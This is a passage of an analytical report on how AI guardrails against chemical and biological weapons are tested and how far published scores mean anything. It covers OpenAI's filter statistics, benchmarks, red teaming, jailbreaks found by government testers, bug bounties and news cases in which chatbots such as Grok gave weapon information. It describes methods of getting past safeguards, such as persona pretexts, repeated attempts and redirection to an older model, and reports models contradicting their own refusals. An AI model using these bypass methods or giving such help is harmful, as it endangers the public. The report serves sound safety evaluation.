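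The test was large enough for OpenAI to publish the numbers. With 772 violating images and a recall of about 90%, the margin of error would be roughly plus or minus two percentage points. The description also leaves unclear how OpenAI measured precision, which requires some harmless images. Either the 772 included harmless pictures on biological subjects or OpenAI took them from somewhere else.

### How one test can give 87.5% and 99%

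OpenAI did publish detailed scores for a more general test of Images 2.0. It wrote 3,112 prompts intended to produce many kinds of forbidden images, including violent and sexual ones, and ran them in standard and thinking modes. An automated grader judged each image ten times, and OpenAI counted the image as a violation if the judgements agreed that it was one. The table is based on these results.

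| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the policy | 685 | 464 |
| Violations the prompt check caught | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Violations the image check caught | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Violations at least one check caught | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Violations both checks missed | 27 | 58 |
| Share of all images that were harmless or blocked | 99.1% | 99.2% |

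In thinking mode, the filters missed one violating image in eight, more than three times the rate in standard mode. Yet the last row makes the two modes look equally safe. The reason is that the percentages have different denominators. Recall divides the violations caught by all violations, while the last row divides the safe results by all images, most of which broke no rule in the first place. The two are related by

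safe share = 1 − (share of images that violate) × (1 − recall).

For standard mode this gives 1 − 0.220 × 0.039 ≈ 99.1%, and for thinking mode 1 − 0.067 × 0.125 ≈ 99.2%. The filters caught a smaller share of violations in thinking mode, but the generator produced far fewer of them, so the two results are nearly equal. OpenAI says it trained the thinking model to turn a forbidden request into a safe picture where possible. The remaining violations were probably subtler than average, which would explain why the filters had more trouble with them.

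The 99% is a poor measure of the filters, because 78% of the images in standard mode and 93% in thinking mode would have counted as safe even if OpenAI had switched the filters off. Recall is the better measure of how well the filters work. The last row is still the right one for judging how often a hostile prompt ends in a forbidden image.

The last row also counts images rather than prompts. Thinking mode produced so few violations on the first run that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to collect more violations, so this mode has more than twice as many images. If each of the 58 missed images came from a different prompt, a forbidden image got through at least once for 1.9% of the prompts. A person who keeps trying therefore has a better chance of getting one than the single-image figure suggests, although repeated attempts also give account reviewers more to notice.

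The checks on images seem to fail more independently than OpenAI's checks on text. In thinking mode, the prompt check missed 52.2% of the violations and the image check missed 23.1%. If those misses were unrelated, both checks would have missed about 56 of the 464 images, and they missed 58. In standard mode, the same calculation gives 20, and the real number was 27. A prompt and a finished picture apparently give the filters different evidence, so checking both is worthwhile.

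These results don't show how well the filters handle biology, because the test combined all of OpenAI's safety categories and the April card does not break the results down. The automated grader may also be less reliable for biology. A model can recognize a bloody scene without special training, but it may not be able to detect whether a diagram of a laboratory procedure is correct. If the grader and the filter both classified a dangerous diagram as harmless, the image would count as safe.

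### Images 2.5 and 2.6

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published on 8 September, covers the next version's two models, Sunburst and Flare, and divides the results by subject into nine categories. Neither biology nor CBRN is among them. A request for a weapon might belong under "Nonviolent & Violent Wrongdoing", though OpenAI doesn't say so.

Wrongdoing prompts had the worst results. Sunburst's forbidden images reached the user for 2.86% of these prompts, compared with 1.09% of all prompts. For Flare the figures were 3.27% and 1.41%. Among the wrongdoing prompts that did not lead to a safe picture, the filters stopped about 78% for Sunburst, compared with 95% across all categories. The wrongdoing percentages are based on small numbers and would fit a sample of 245 prompts, with seven failures for Sunburst, eight for Flare and six for Images 2.0. OpenAI found no statistically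 significant difference between the old and new models in how often forbidden images got through, either in this category or overall.

The new test also shows why scores from different system cards are hard to compare. Forbidden images from Images 2.0, the baseline, reached the user for 1.64% of the prompts. In April, the figure for the same generator in standard mode was 0.87%. A different set of prompts or a changed filter could easily account for the increase, so the generator had not necessarily become less safe.

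OpenAI tested biology differently than in April. It had the image generator draw its answers to existing tests of language models' biology knowledge. Each picture had to contain the reasoning and a final answer, but OpenAI graded only the answer. Neither Sunburst nor Flare reached the High threshold, but OpenAI kept the safeguards for a High-capability model, including the image-specific policy, as a precaution. It again described the monitor's recall and precision as comparable to those of the text filters, and this time it did not give the number of test images either.

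Images 2.5 may be no less dangerous than its predecessor. OpenAI said only that it would treat Images 2.0 as having reached the threshold, not that it had. The two tests also measured different things. A generator can do poorly on hard biology questions and still draw an accurate infographic of a simple procedure, and the April expert was concerned with infographics. OpenAI was therefore right to keep the safeguards, even apart from the general case for caution.

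OpenAI also extended the filters to analyse uploaded pictures and prompts together for signs of a malicious edit. This addresses cases where a drawing and a request are each harmless alone but harmful together, although OpenAI published no separate score for this check.

Images 2.6 followed on 4 November 2026 and added short looping animations (GIFs). OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists its system card, which covers the model's abilities, safety tests and safeguards. Sora has ended, but GIFs also have several frames, so they bring back some of the difficulty of checking video, though without a soundtrack.

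People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). If the filters wrongly blocked one harmless image in 10,000, they would block about 400,000 a week. The failure rate of 0.87% in the April test does not imply 35 million forbidden images a week, because OpenAI wrote the test prompts to provoke violations, whereas most users presumably want birthday cards and product photographs.

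### Breaking a rule and giving usable help

Neither NPR's videos nor the images that worried OpenAI's expert show a released image or video generator giving a member of the public working help with a weapon. The videos reached a user of a released product, but their errors made them useless. The expert thought some of the images might be useful, but those came from OpenAI's own test, and OpenAI responded with a policy and a filter to block such pictures.

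NPR's videos may not have broken OpenAI's rule. The wording OpenAI adopted three weeks later bans use of its tools for the purpose of developing, obtaining or using a weapon, and a journalist testing an app has no such purpose. The same doubt would apply to a picture from SpaceXSI's tools. Google's rule covers content, so a labeled diagram could break it no matter who asked for it.

OpenAI says it now evaluates the outputs of its image generators by their real risk of harm, rather than simply by whether they match a list of forbidden categories. For example, a cartoon of a mad scientist holding a glowing flask may match the chemical weapons category, but it doesn't teach anyone how to make a weapon. Counting it as a failure would make the filters look worse than they are, and blocking it would frustrate an illustrator for no benefit.

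Almost anyone can see that a video is about a nerve agent, but judging its real risk takes a specialist who can tell whether the instructions would work. A novice may not notice an error that ruins the procedure, and an expert who could correct it has less need of the video. The errors in NPR's videos reduced the harm the videos could do, but they were not a deliberate safeguard, and such errors should become rarer as generators improve. OpenAI lists more accurate infographics among the improvements in Images 2.5.

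## How are the filters tested, and what do the scores show?

Testers check guardrails in two basic ways. They can run a fixed set of prompts and count the safe answers, which gives a score that is easy to compare between models. They can also attack the product and report what gets through, which may reveal weaknesses the fixed prompts miss. Attacking the product is closer to what a determined user would do, but the results depend heavily on the attackers' skill, time and inside knowledge.

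### Fixed sets of prompts

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one test that used attacker models, which are AI models that write prompts to get past other models' refusals. OpenAI told them to get harmful help from its earlier GPT models, then collected a fixed set of the prompts on biology, violence and cyber attacks. It ran the set with the production filters off, so the scores measure only how well each model refuses by itself. The table shows the share of biology prompts each model refused.

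| Biology prompts | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |

Part of the large apparent jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra may come from how OpenAI chose the prompts. Suppose an old model refuses 96% of hostile prompts, and the testers keep only the 4% that succeed. The old model will then score close to zero on that set, while a new model that is no better overall but has unrelated weaknesses would still refuse about 96% of it. OpenAI says the older models' low scores are expected for this reason. A fairer comparison is between Astra and two cheaper models released later in September, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, because the prompts targeted models older than all three. Astra still leads them by roughly 12 to 25 percentage points.

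A model can also do well because its training included similar attacks. To check for this, OpenAI took half of the test prompts from an attacker model that had not supplied any of the training data.

GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3% of the severe prompts in this test, compared with 94.3% in the ordinary refusal test described earlier. Both figures can be right because the severe prompts were written to beat models like Sol, while the ordinary test mixes synthetic, red-team and real prompts. Neither figure is the failure rate for real users, who send a different mix of requests and also face the filters.

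Outside groups also write fixed sets of test prompts. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a set from SecureBio, with 542 biology prompts that 15 experts with doctorates wrote and checked in three rounds of review. By the benchmark's standard, a model should refuse 398 of the prompts when they come from the general public and answer the other 144. The prompts vary in tone, length and detail so that a model cannot do well just by reacting to alarming words. They don't try to get around safeguards, so the benchmark measures which requests a product refuses, not how hard its safeguards are to bypass.

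The 144 harmless prompts matter because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the rest. OpenAI suspects that some of GPT-6 Luna's higher scores in the company's own tests reflect a general tendency to refuse even legitimate requests.

When SecureBio ran BioTIER on Astra with safeguards, the system refused 82.9% of the prompts SecureBio thinks it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. Astra refused less here than in OpenAI's adversarial test, which had no filters, probably because SecureBio and OpenAI disagree about what to refuse. If SecureBio used the full set, Astra answered about 68 of the 398 prompts it was supposed to refuse. All 68 could be among the 149 on dual-use research, which SecureBio would reserve for verified researchers but OpenAI may partly allow. The 82.9% is therefore not the recall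 of OpenAI's filters. But unlike a test of whether a model follows its company's rule, an outside test can show that the rule itself is too loose.

### How scores go out of date

A test set stops being useful once models score almost perfectly on it, because they may still fail on a harder one. In 2025, ChatGPT agent gave no unsafe answers about violent wrongdoing on OpenAI's older standard test, but it gave them in 6.7% of cases on a harder set based on real conversations. OpenAI said it would soon stop publishing the older results.

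A score can also become outdated when the company changes the product. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports results from running the same prompts repeatedly on released models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 46% of the hazardous prompts to 74%, and almost all of its later refusals were classifier blocks. Grok 4.7's refusal rate fell from 88.5% to about 80% in roughly a month. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the 144 harmless prompts on 29 October 2026 and 56.7% a week later, about 28 more prompts, while still refusing nearly all the hazardous ones.

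SecureBio attributes the changes in Grok and Claude to blocks in the API, the interface that developers use to build a model into their own software. This suggests that the companies adjusted their filters rather than the models. It also means that the filters in the companies' own apps could have changed differently. A system card describes the safeguards at or shortly before release, so two months later it may describe settings that the company has replaced.

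### The attack on ChatGPT agent

OpenAI published unusually detailed figures on its red teaming of ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It recruited 16 experienced testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety and gave them a version of the web product with refusal training and early filters. Each tester chose a scoring guide that listed content an attacker might need, then tried to get as much of it as possible.

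The testers made 179 submissions, each containing one or more conversations. They considered 110 unsafe and the other 69 safe but worth a closer look, including 25 in which the agent had apparently been too cautious. Sixteen of the 179 exceeded OpenAI's internal threshold for biological risk. OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided, after a manual review, that its policy allowed the content.

The campaign shows that specialists could get material above OpenAI's own threshold out of a product close to release. The 16 cases out of 179 (9%) are not a failure rate, because the testers submitted only the conversations they found interesting, and the total leaves out the many attempts that presumably led nowhere. There may also have been fewer than 16 failures, since OpenAI reclassified some of the cases as allowed and did not publish how many. The results also don't show how much the testers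 would have found after the fixes.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested the same product for 40 hours over two weeks. It found three partial weaknesses, each of which got past some layers of safeguards but not all. FAR.AI concluded that the agent seemed more resistant than other models it had tested similarly. It also warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent while it reasoned and used tools, so a failure in that monitoring could undermine the rest.

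OpenAI also used the campaign to test its account reviews. It sent two days of the testers' traffic through its normal enforcement process, which placed every active tester in the queue for high-risk accounts, and staff then banned them all. These accounts were easy to catch because the testers were asking for dangerous material as persistently as they could. Someone who asked a few borderline questions would leave much weaker evidence. Because all the accounts belonged to testers, the exercise could not measure how often the process flags innocent people.

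### What government testers found

Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested prototypes before the release. OpenAI supplied the biological questions. It also gave AISI information that ordinary users don't have, including the text of its safety policy and the reasoning of its monitors.

Over four rounds of testing and repair, AISI found seven universal jailbreaks, which are ways around the safeguards that work for many different forbidden requests. AISI began its work on o3, an older OpenAI model with earlier safeguards, but all seven jailbreaks later worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched them. When it published the results, it still planned to send AISI the updated system for further testing.

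FAR.AI found no complete bypass in 40 hours, while AISI found seven. The difference may be due to AISI's inside information, the older safeguards it started with, or the time it spent, which OpenAI did not publish. Inside information helps testers find faults efficiently, but it also makes the test harder for the product than an ordinary attack, so a member of the public might not have found seven bypasses, or any.

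AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025, summarizes two years of tests on several companies' products (*Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, 2025). AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. With these, it could reliably get answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. AISI had announced no newer edition of the report by late October 2026.

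The safeguards had nevertheless become harder to defeat. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert got past the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known method, but needed more than seven hours and a new method to get past the second's. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. That is correct for the two systems compared, but they are too few to establish a trend. AISI found that some other recent systems could still be bypassed with basic, widely available methods, and that bypasses were often much easier to find for subjects other than biology. Some systems answered certain malicious requests without any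 bypass.

More capable models were not reliably better protected. In data from a public attack competition, the models' scientific ability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. AISI thinks resistance depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences. An app may therefore be poorly guarded even if it runs on an advanced model.

The number of hours an expert needs to bypass a system is more informative than a pass or fail, since every system AISI tested would have failed. But those hours measure how long it takes to find a bypass for the first time. If the finder publishes it, the next person may need only minutes, as the expert did with the first of the two systems. How long a safeguard holds in practice therefore also depends on how quickly the company learns of a bypass and fixes it.

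The hours may also become less meaningful as companies automate the attacks. One part of OpenAI's automated red teaming of Astra used about 200,000 hours of graphics processor time, equal to running one processor for nearly 23 years, not counting the computing used by the attacker models. The tests covered Astra together with its safeguards, and the automated attackers had access to OpenAI's internal policies and Astra's reasoning. Known bypasses did not work materially better than before. The tests also found new bypasses that got Astra to help with cyber attacks, and OpenAI took measures against them. OpenAI published no comparable result for new biological bypasses.

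### Bug bounties

In a bug bounty, a company pays people other than its staff and contractors for the faults they find. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) asked researchers to find a single prompt that would make ChatGPT agent answer ten forbidden questions on biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) set a similar ten-question challenge for GPT-5 that September.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, offered $25,000 to the first person to write a single prompt that got the model to answer five biology questions from a new chat without triggering moderation. The program covered only GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop, an OpenAI app for programming, so it did not directly test the ChatGPT app that most consumers use.

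On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned this into a permanent private programme, added GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward to $50,000. Researchers must apply, describe their experience and sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether anyone had won the earlier prize. It may have raised the reward because bypasses had become harder to find, or because it wanted more applicants.

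A bounty can usefully continue after release, when the filters and the model may have changed. But an unclaimed prize is evidence of strong safeguards only if many capable people tried for it. Unless OpenAI publishes how many people took part, how many hours they spent and how often they succeeded, the public can learn almost nothing from the programme about how many faults there are, even if it helps OpenAI fix some.

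### When an attacker can try again

As the example of NPR's test showed, a filter that does well on single attempts can still fail against someone who keeps trying. In general, if a system blocks each forbidden attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, it blocks all of *n* attempts with probability

*p*ⁿ.

A system that blocks 99% of attempts has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of blocking 100 attempts in a row, so an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The table gives the chance of blocking every attempt for other values.

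| Share of single attempts blocked | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The small difference between 99% and 99.9% in a system card matters a great deal, because a system that fails a tenth as often can withstand about ten times as many attempts.

Real attempts are not independent, which can help either the defender or the attacker. If a filter always treats the same request the same way, sending it 100 times is no more likely to succeed than sending it once. An attacker who learns from the refusals may do better than the formula predicts. If the chance of success is 1% for each of the first 50 attempts and 2% for each of the next 50, the chance that the system blocks all 100 is 0.99⁵⁰ × 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 22%.

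The formula also ignores account reviews. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each blocked attempt carries a 5% risk that the company closes the account before the next one. The chance that the attacker gets an answer before losing the account is then

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 17%,

instead of 63%. A new account would give the attacker another chance, so the benefit depends on whether the company can recognize people it has already banned. OpenAI says it takes measures against this.

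OpenAI assumes that somebody trying to make a weapon would need repeated help with different problems, so it is less concerned about a single response that gets past one layer. Suppose an attacker needs ten separate answers and makes 100 independent attempts at each. If a filter blocks 99% of attempts, the attacker has about a 63% chance of getting any one answer, but only a 0.63¹⁰ ≈ 1% chance of getting all ten. This calculation doesn't apply if the attacker finds a universal jailbreak, which would open the way to all ten answers. That is why red teams look for universal jailbreaks and why OpenAI's bounty requires one prompt to clear every question.

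OpenAI tested Astra against automated attackers that made repeated attempts, conversing with the model and changing their approach based on its answers. Astra passed a test of *n* attempts only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. It did better than earlier models, which is stronger evidence of progress than the results on the fixed set because the attackers could adapt to each model. They also differed considerably from the attackers used in training. But OpenAI again tested the model without its filters, so the results do not show how many attempts the complete product would withstand.

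### Who sets the test, and what the public can check

The company usually chooses the test questions, decides what counts as a failure and grades the answers. It may keep some of this control even when outsiders do the testing. OpenAI wrote the biological queries that the government testers used on ChatGPT agent, and its reviewers decided that some of the 16 worrying submissions were allowed. Those decisions may have been correct, but OpenAI had an interest in the result, and nobody outside the company could check them.

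The published account of Astra's human red teaming is less informative than the one for ChatGPT agent. Four private organisations attacked the safeguards and could see at which stage the system had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which are based on how much forbidden behaviour a bypass unlocks and how much it damages the model's abilities. OpenAI described the detailed grading only for cyber attacks. It also did not name the organisations or report how long they worked, and finding no jailbreak in 1,000 hours would be much stronger evidence than finding none in ten.

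Companies have a good reason to withhold some of this information. Publishing a prompt that produced dangerous instructions could let others obtain them too, and the answer itself is hazardous. OpenAI tested Astra's safeguards with three detailed scenarios it had developed, each with a different pathogen and type of attacker. It showed the scenarios to selected outside experts but not to the public, because the details might be dangerous. It also keeps a fuller internal report on its safeguards, parts of which could be useful to attackers. Published test questions could also end up in the training data of later models, which would make the test worthless.

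But secrecy makes outside checking much harder. Without the questions and answers, an independent biologist cannot tell whether the test was difficult, whether the grader recognized a dangerous answer, or whether a fix addressed the cause of a failure. Customers cannot compare products either. AISI doesn't name the two systems in its comparison of 10 minutes and seven hours, so readers know that some products are much weaker than others but not which to avoid.

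The danger of publishing prompts does not justify withholding every number. OpenAI could report that 16 of 179 submissions exceeded its threshold without helping anyone repeat them, and AISI could report its hours just as safely. Companies could also publish the number of attempts, the recall for each CBRN hazard and the results of retests after a repair. A very poor score might draw attackers to a product, but the company could delay publication until it had fixed the fault. The missing CBRN score for Sora 2 and the missing recall for Images 2.0 are hard to defend on safety grounds alone.

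SecureBio shares its BioTIER benchmark with AI developers and publishes the scores on a public dashboard, so outsiders can follow changes without seeing all the prompts. This is a reasonable compromise, but a developer could train a model or filter on the prompts, which would raise its score even if it became no better at stopping other dangerous requests.

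## What have chatbots been seen to produce despite the bans?

In 2026, three news organisations reported that chatbots had given out information on chemical or biological weapons. In January, the British radio station LBC published a test, which Henrys described in *Grok instructs users how to make chemical weapons*. In April, The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* drew on scientists' conversations with several chatbots. In July, The Wall Street Journal wrote about ordinary users of ChatGPT. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarized the Journal's findings for the technology site Gizmodo.

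| Report | Product | Period | Who judged the answers | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | ChatGPT | From summer 2025 | Unnamed experts on biology and terrorism | OpenAI designs its models to decline harmful requests and can disrupt misuse |
| The New York Times, test version | An unreleased chatbot | Summer 2025 | The scientist who tested it | None, because he could not name the company |
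| The New York Times, public products | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude | Up to April 2026 | The scientists themselves and seven outside experts | The answers lacked the detail needed to cause harm |
| Henrys for LBC | Grok | Up to January 2026 | Specialists in chemical weapons | An automated email dismissing the media |

### Answers to ordinary users

The Journal's report, if accurate, is the most troubling of the three because the people asking were apparently members of the public, not testers. Its sources included current and former employees of AI companies, policy advisers and researchers who study biological weapons. They described hundreds of users around the world who had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons, so fewer users asked about biological weapons than the headline suggests. Someone who asks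 about a poison may also be planning a single murder, which is serious but not the mass-casualty attack that OpenAI's biological safeguards are mainly meant to prevent.

Some of these users received step-by-step guides that a high school biology student could follow, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) gives the impression that ChatGPT supplied workable answers to all of the hundreds, but far fewer may have received one.

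Experts later read the conversations and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". The Journal learned this from unnamed people familiar with the matter. Pearl doesn't report how many conversations the experts read or what share they considered accurate. It's also unclear whether the accurate answers were about common poisons or about pathogens that could start an epidemic.

OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report them to the authorities. It told the Journal that it contacts law enforcement when it sees a credible danger. That policy has become part of a wider debate about when companies should call the police. The suspensions show that account review can find such users, though in these cases only after they had received answers.

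The New York Times reported a separate case in which police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a physician and accused him of trying to extract the poison ricin for an attack on behalf of the Islamic State group. A lead investigator told the newspaper that the man had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI said that, based on public reports, he had looked for information already available online, and Google said it knew too little to comment. The case is evidence that a suspected terrorist turned to consumer AI products for help, but it doesn't show what answers he got or whether a filter failed.

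### GPT-5's risk rating

According to The Decoder's summary, the Journal also reported that OpenAI internally rated GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because the model could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, yet OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn. A lower rating could have practical consequences, because OpenAI activates its special safeguards for biology and chemistry when it classifies a model as High.

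OpenAI's own documents are hard to reconcile with this account. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 7 August, treated the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking as High, again as a precaution without definitive evidence. On 12 November, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) stated that the company was still treating GPT-5.1 as High and applying the corresponding safeguards. The Journal's sources may have meant an internal rating that differed from the published one, or a rating for only some GPT-5 models.

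The second possibility is worth considering because GPT-5 was a group of models. A fast model answered most questions in ChatGPT, while a router sent the harder ones to a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. In August, OpenAI announced the High classification only for gpt-5-thinking. The following May, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) called GPT-5.5 Instant the first of the company's fast "Instant" models to be treated as High. Apparently, the fast models of the previous nine months did not have that classification, even though the November addendum refers to GPT-5.1 as a whole.

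If OpenAI applied the safeguards according to the classification, many ChatGPT conversations in those months ran on a model without its strictest biological protections. OpenAI may have thought the fast models too weak to need them. That would be reasonable for help with engineering a virus, but most of the reported questions were about simple poisons, which a fairly weak model can still explain. This is only a possible explanation, since neither Pearl nor The Decoder identifies which model gave which answer.

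### The instruction to refuse less

Executives reportedly told OpenAI's staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because excessive refusals would block health researchers. OpenAI had published a similar argument in the GPT-5 system card. It considered flat refusals effective against openly malicious requests but unreliable when users hide their purpose. It also thought them a poor fit for dual-use questions, which a model can often answer safely in general terms.

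OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5 with a method it calls safe-completions. The training focuses on whether the answer is safe rather than on the user's apparent intentions, and rewards the model for being as helpful as the policy allows. In OpenAI's comparisons with o3, an older model trained to refuse, GPT-5 was safer, especially on dual-use prompts. Its remaining failures were less severe, and its answers were much more helpful.

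So fewer refusals don't necessarily mean more dangerous answers, but the method works only if the model reliably stops at the general explanation. Safe-completions should have prevented answers like a step-by-step guide to making a poison. If the Journal's sources are right, both the training and the filters failed in those conversations.

### The unreleased chatbot

The most alarming conversation reported by The New York Times was with a chatbot that had not yet been released. An AI company had hired David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University who has advised the US government on biological threats, to test it. One evening in the summer of 2025, the chatbot gave him a plan for an attack with a modified pathogen, including answers to questions he hadn't thought to ask. The company later added some guardrails, but Relman considered them insufficient. A confidentiality agreement prevents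 him from naming the product.

Relman was red teaming, so his experience is good evidence of what the underlying model could do, but it can't show that a released guardrail failed. His doubts about the repairs are more relevant to the public, but because of the confidentiality agreement, nobody else can check whether he was right by asking the finished product the same questions.

### Answers from public products

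Scientists also gave The New York Times more than a dozen conversations showing that publicly available chatbots could give dangerous answers too. Many came from Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI and has warned about synthetic biology for years. He sometimes posed as a crime writer or an ethicist, and often as a scientist interested in viruses. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all gave him answers he found worrying.

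An anonymous scientist in the American Midwest asked Google's report-writing tool, Deep Research, for a protocol for making a virus that had once caused a pandemic. He found errors in the 8,000-word answer but thought it could still have significantly helped someone with malicious intent. If he worded the request as plainly as the newspaper describes, this is a more basic failure than if he had cleverly disguised it.

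One of Esvelt's conversations with ChatGPT shows why counting refusals can mislead. ChatGPT told him that it would not help model how biological material spreads through the air because such help would be too easy to misuse. It then modelled the spread of pollen over a large city. A test that only checked for refusal wording would have recorded this as a success. OpenAI said the example did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause harm, which may be true of pollen, but the model had still given the kind of help it had just refused to give.

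Anthropic had adjusted Claude's filters to block discussion of a particular microbe that threatens agriculture. When the newspaper's reporters asked about it in another conversation, Claude refused and suggested continuing with an older model, which then discussed the microbe in detail. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said the company directs users to older models on purpose because they are less likely to provide harmful information. That may be right on average, but in this case the user could get around the new filter by accepting the app's suggestion.

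Anthropic, OpenAI and Google said that the conversations lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm. (The New York Times disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Google added that its biologists had reviewed Esvelt's chats with an earlier version of Gemini and found the information harmless and publicly available. But it also said that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious requests, including the one for the virus protocol. The change suggests that Google did not want its product to give that answer again, though a cautious company might block even a harmless answer.

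### Grok and its competitors

In LBC's test, Grok at first treated some details as restricted and tried to move the conversation to safer topics. The station's journalists got past this in less than five minutes, according to Henrys. Grok then gave them instructions for making ricin and two poison gases, and information about weaponizing anthrax. The British government called the findings deeply concerning and raised them with xAI, as SpaceXSI was then called. Before publication, the company answered LBC's request for comment only with an automated email reading "Legacy Media Lies".

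The journalists tried to get similar answers from three other chatbots. LBC's *Top terror expert warns 'we can't underestimate' impact of AI on terrorism* reported that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot gave them nothing usable and that Claude ended the conversation. The comparison is more informative than Grok's failure alone, because the same people wanted the same information from all four products and only Grok supplied it. This doesn't show that the other three were safe, since the scientists who spoke to The New York Times got worrying answers from two of them.

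Jonathan Hall, Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, blamed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot. He said Grok was told to refuse when a user clearly intended to build a weapon, whereas Claude was told not to give any information that could be used to create one. This resembles the difference between banning a purpose and banning content, and users can evade a ban on a purpose by not revealing their intentions. Hall's explanation is plausible, but LBC's test could not separate the effect of the instructions from that of Grok's training and filters.

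The result may also be out of date. A later version, Grok 4.7, refused most of SecureBio's hazardous biology prompts in the autumn of 2026. But SecureBio, unlike LBC's journalists, did not try to get past the safeguards.

### The missing denominator

Like NPR's test of Sora, the three reports can't show how often the guardrails fail. That would require two numbers:

failure rate = forbidden requests answered / all forbidden requests.

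The reports give examples of forbidden answers but don't give the total number of forbidden requests, which includes those the products blocked. Suppose ChatGPT gave 100 forbidden answers to the users in the Journal's report. If people made 1,000 forbidden requests in that period, ChatGPT failed 10% of the time, a poor result. If they made 100,000, it failed 0.1% of the time, which would rival the best biology scores OpenAI has published.

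Even the first number, the Journal's "hundreds", is uncertain because it presumably includes only people OpenAI noticed. To use invented figures, 300 known users would mean 500 in total if OpenAI's reviews detect 60% of them, but 3,000 if they detect 10%. A company that searches its traffic carefully will also find more cases for its employees to tell journalists about, while one that hardly looks may seem to have no problem. The Journal's report is therefore not evidence that ChatGPT was worse guarded than its competitors.

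The scientists' conversations are a selection, like the submissions from OpenAI's testers of ChatGPT agent, because people tend to share the ones that alarmed them. But the selection can also make the products look safer than they are. Esvelt withheld some conversations he thought were too dangerous to share, so the published examples may not include the worst.

LBC didn't report a failure rate, but it did report that its test took five minutes, half the time AISI's expert needed to defeat the weaker of the two systems AISI compared. The requests and standards for success were different, so this doesn't rank the products, but it does suggest that Grok offered little resistance to a determined amateur. Reporters could make such investigations far more informative by also publishing the number of attempts and refusals, and the model and date of each conversation.

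OpenAI's test scores can't show how often real users get banned content because, as the company warns in its GPT-5.1 addendum, error rates on deliberately difficult tests do not represent average traffic. Better evidence is possible, since the same document reports that OpenAI made early estimates of how often real users received undesired answers in conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

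OpenAI could attempt the same for CBRN requests, but very rare failures are hard to measure. If reviewers found no forbidden answers in a random sample of a million conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about three in a million (with 95% confidence). At that rate, a billion conversations would contain about 3,000 forbidden answers. OpenAI would get a more useful estimate by sampling mainly from conversations its topic classifier had flagged, as long as it also checked some of the rest.

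### Whether the answers would work

The specialists who read the conversations for The New York Times had different concerns. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found some of the ideas for spreading an infection creative and realistic. Jens Kuhn, an expert on biological weapons, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists, who may find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make it. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could build a virus at all and compared the task to reassembling a Swiss watch, but he too was concerned about experienced people. These views are compatible because an expert may be able to use an answer that a novice can't.

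An incorrect answer can also be harmful. Experts LBC consulted said that Grok's guidance on ricin could cause serious harm, including accidental poisoning of the person following it.

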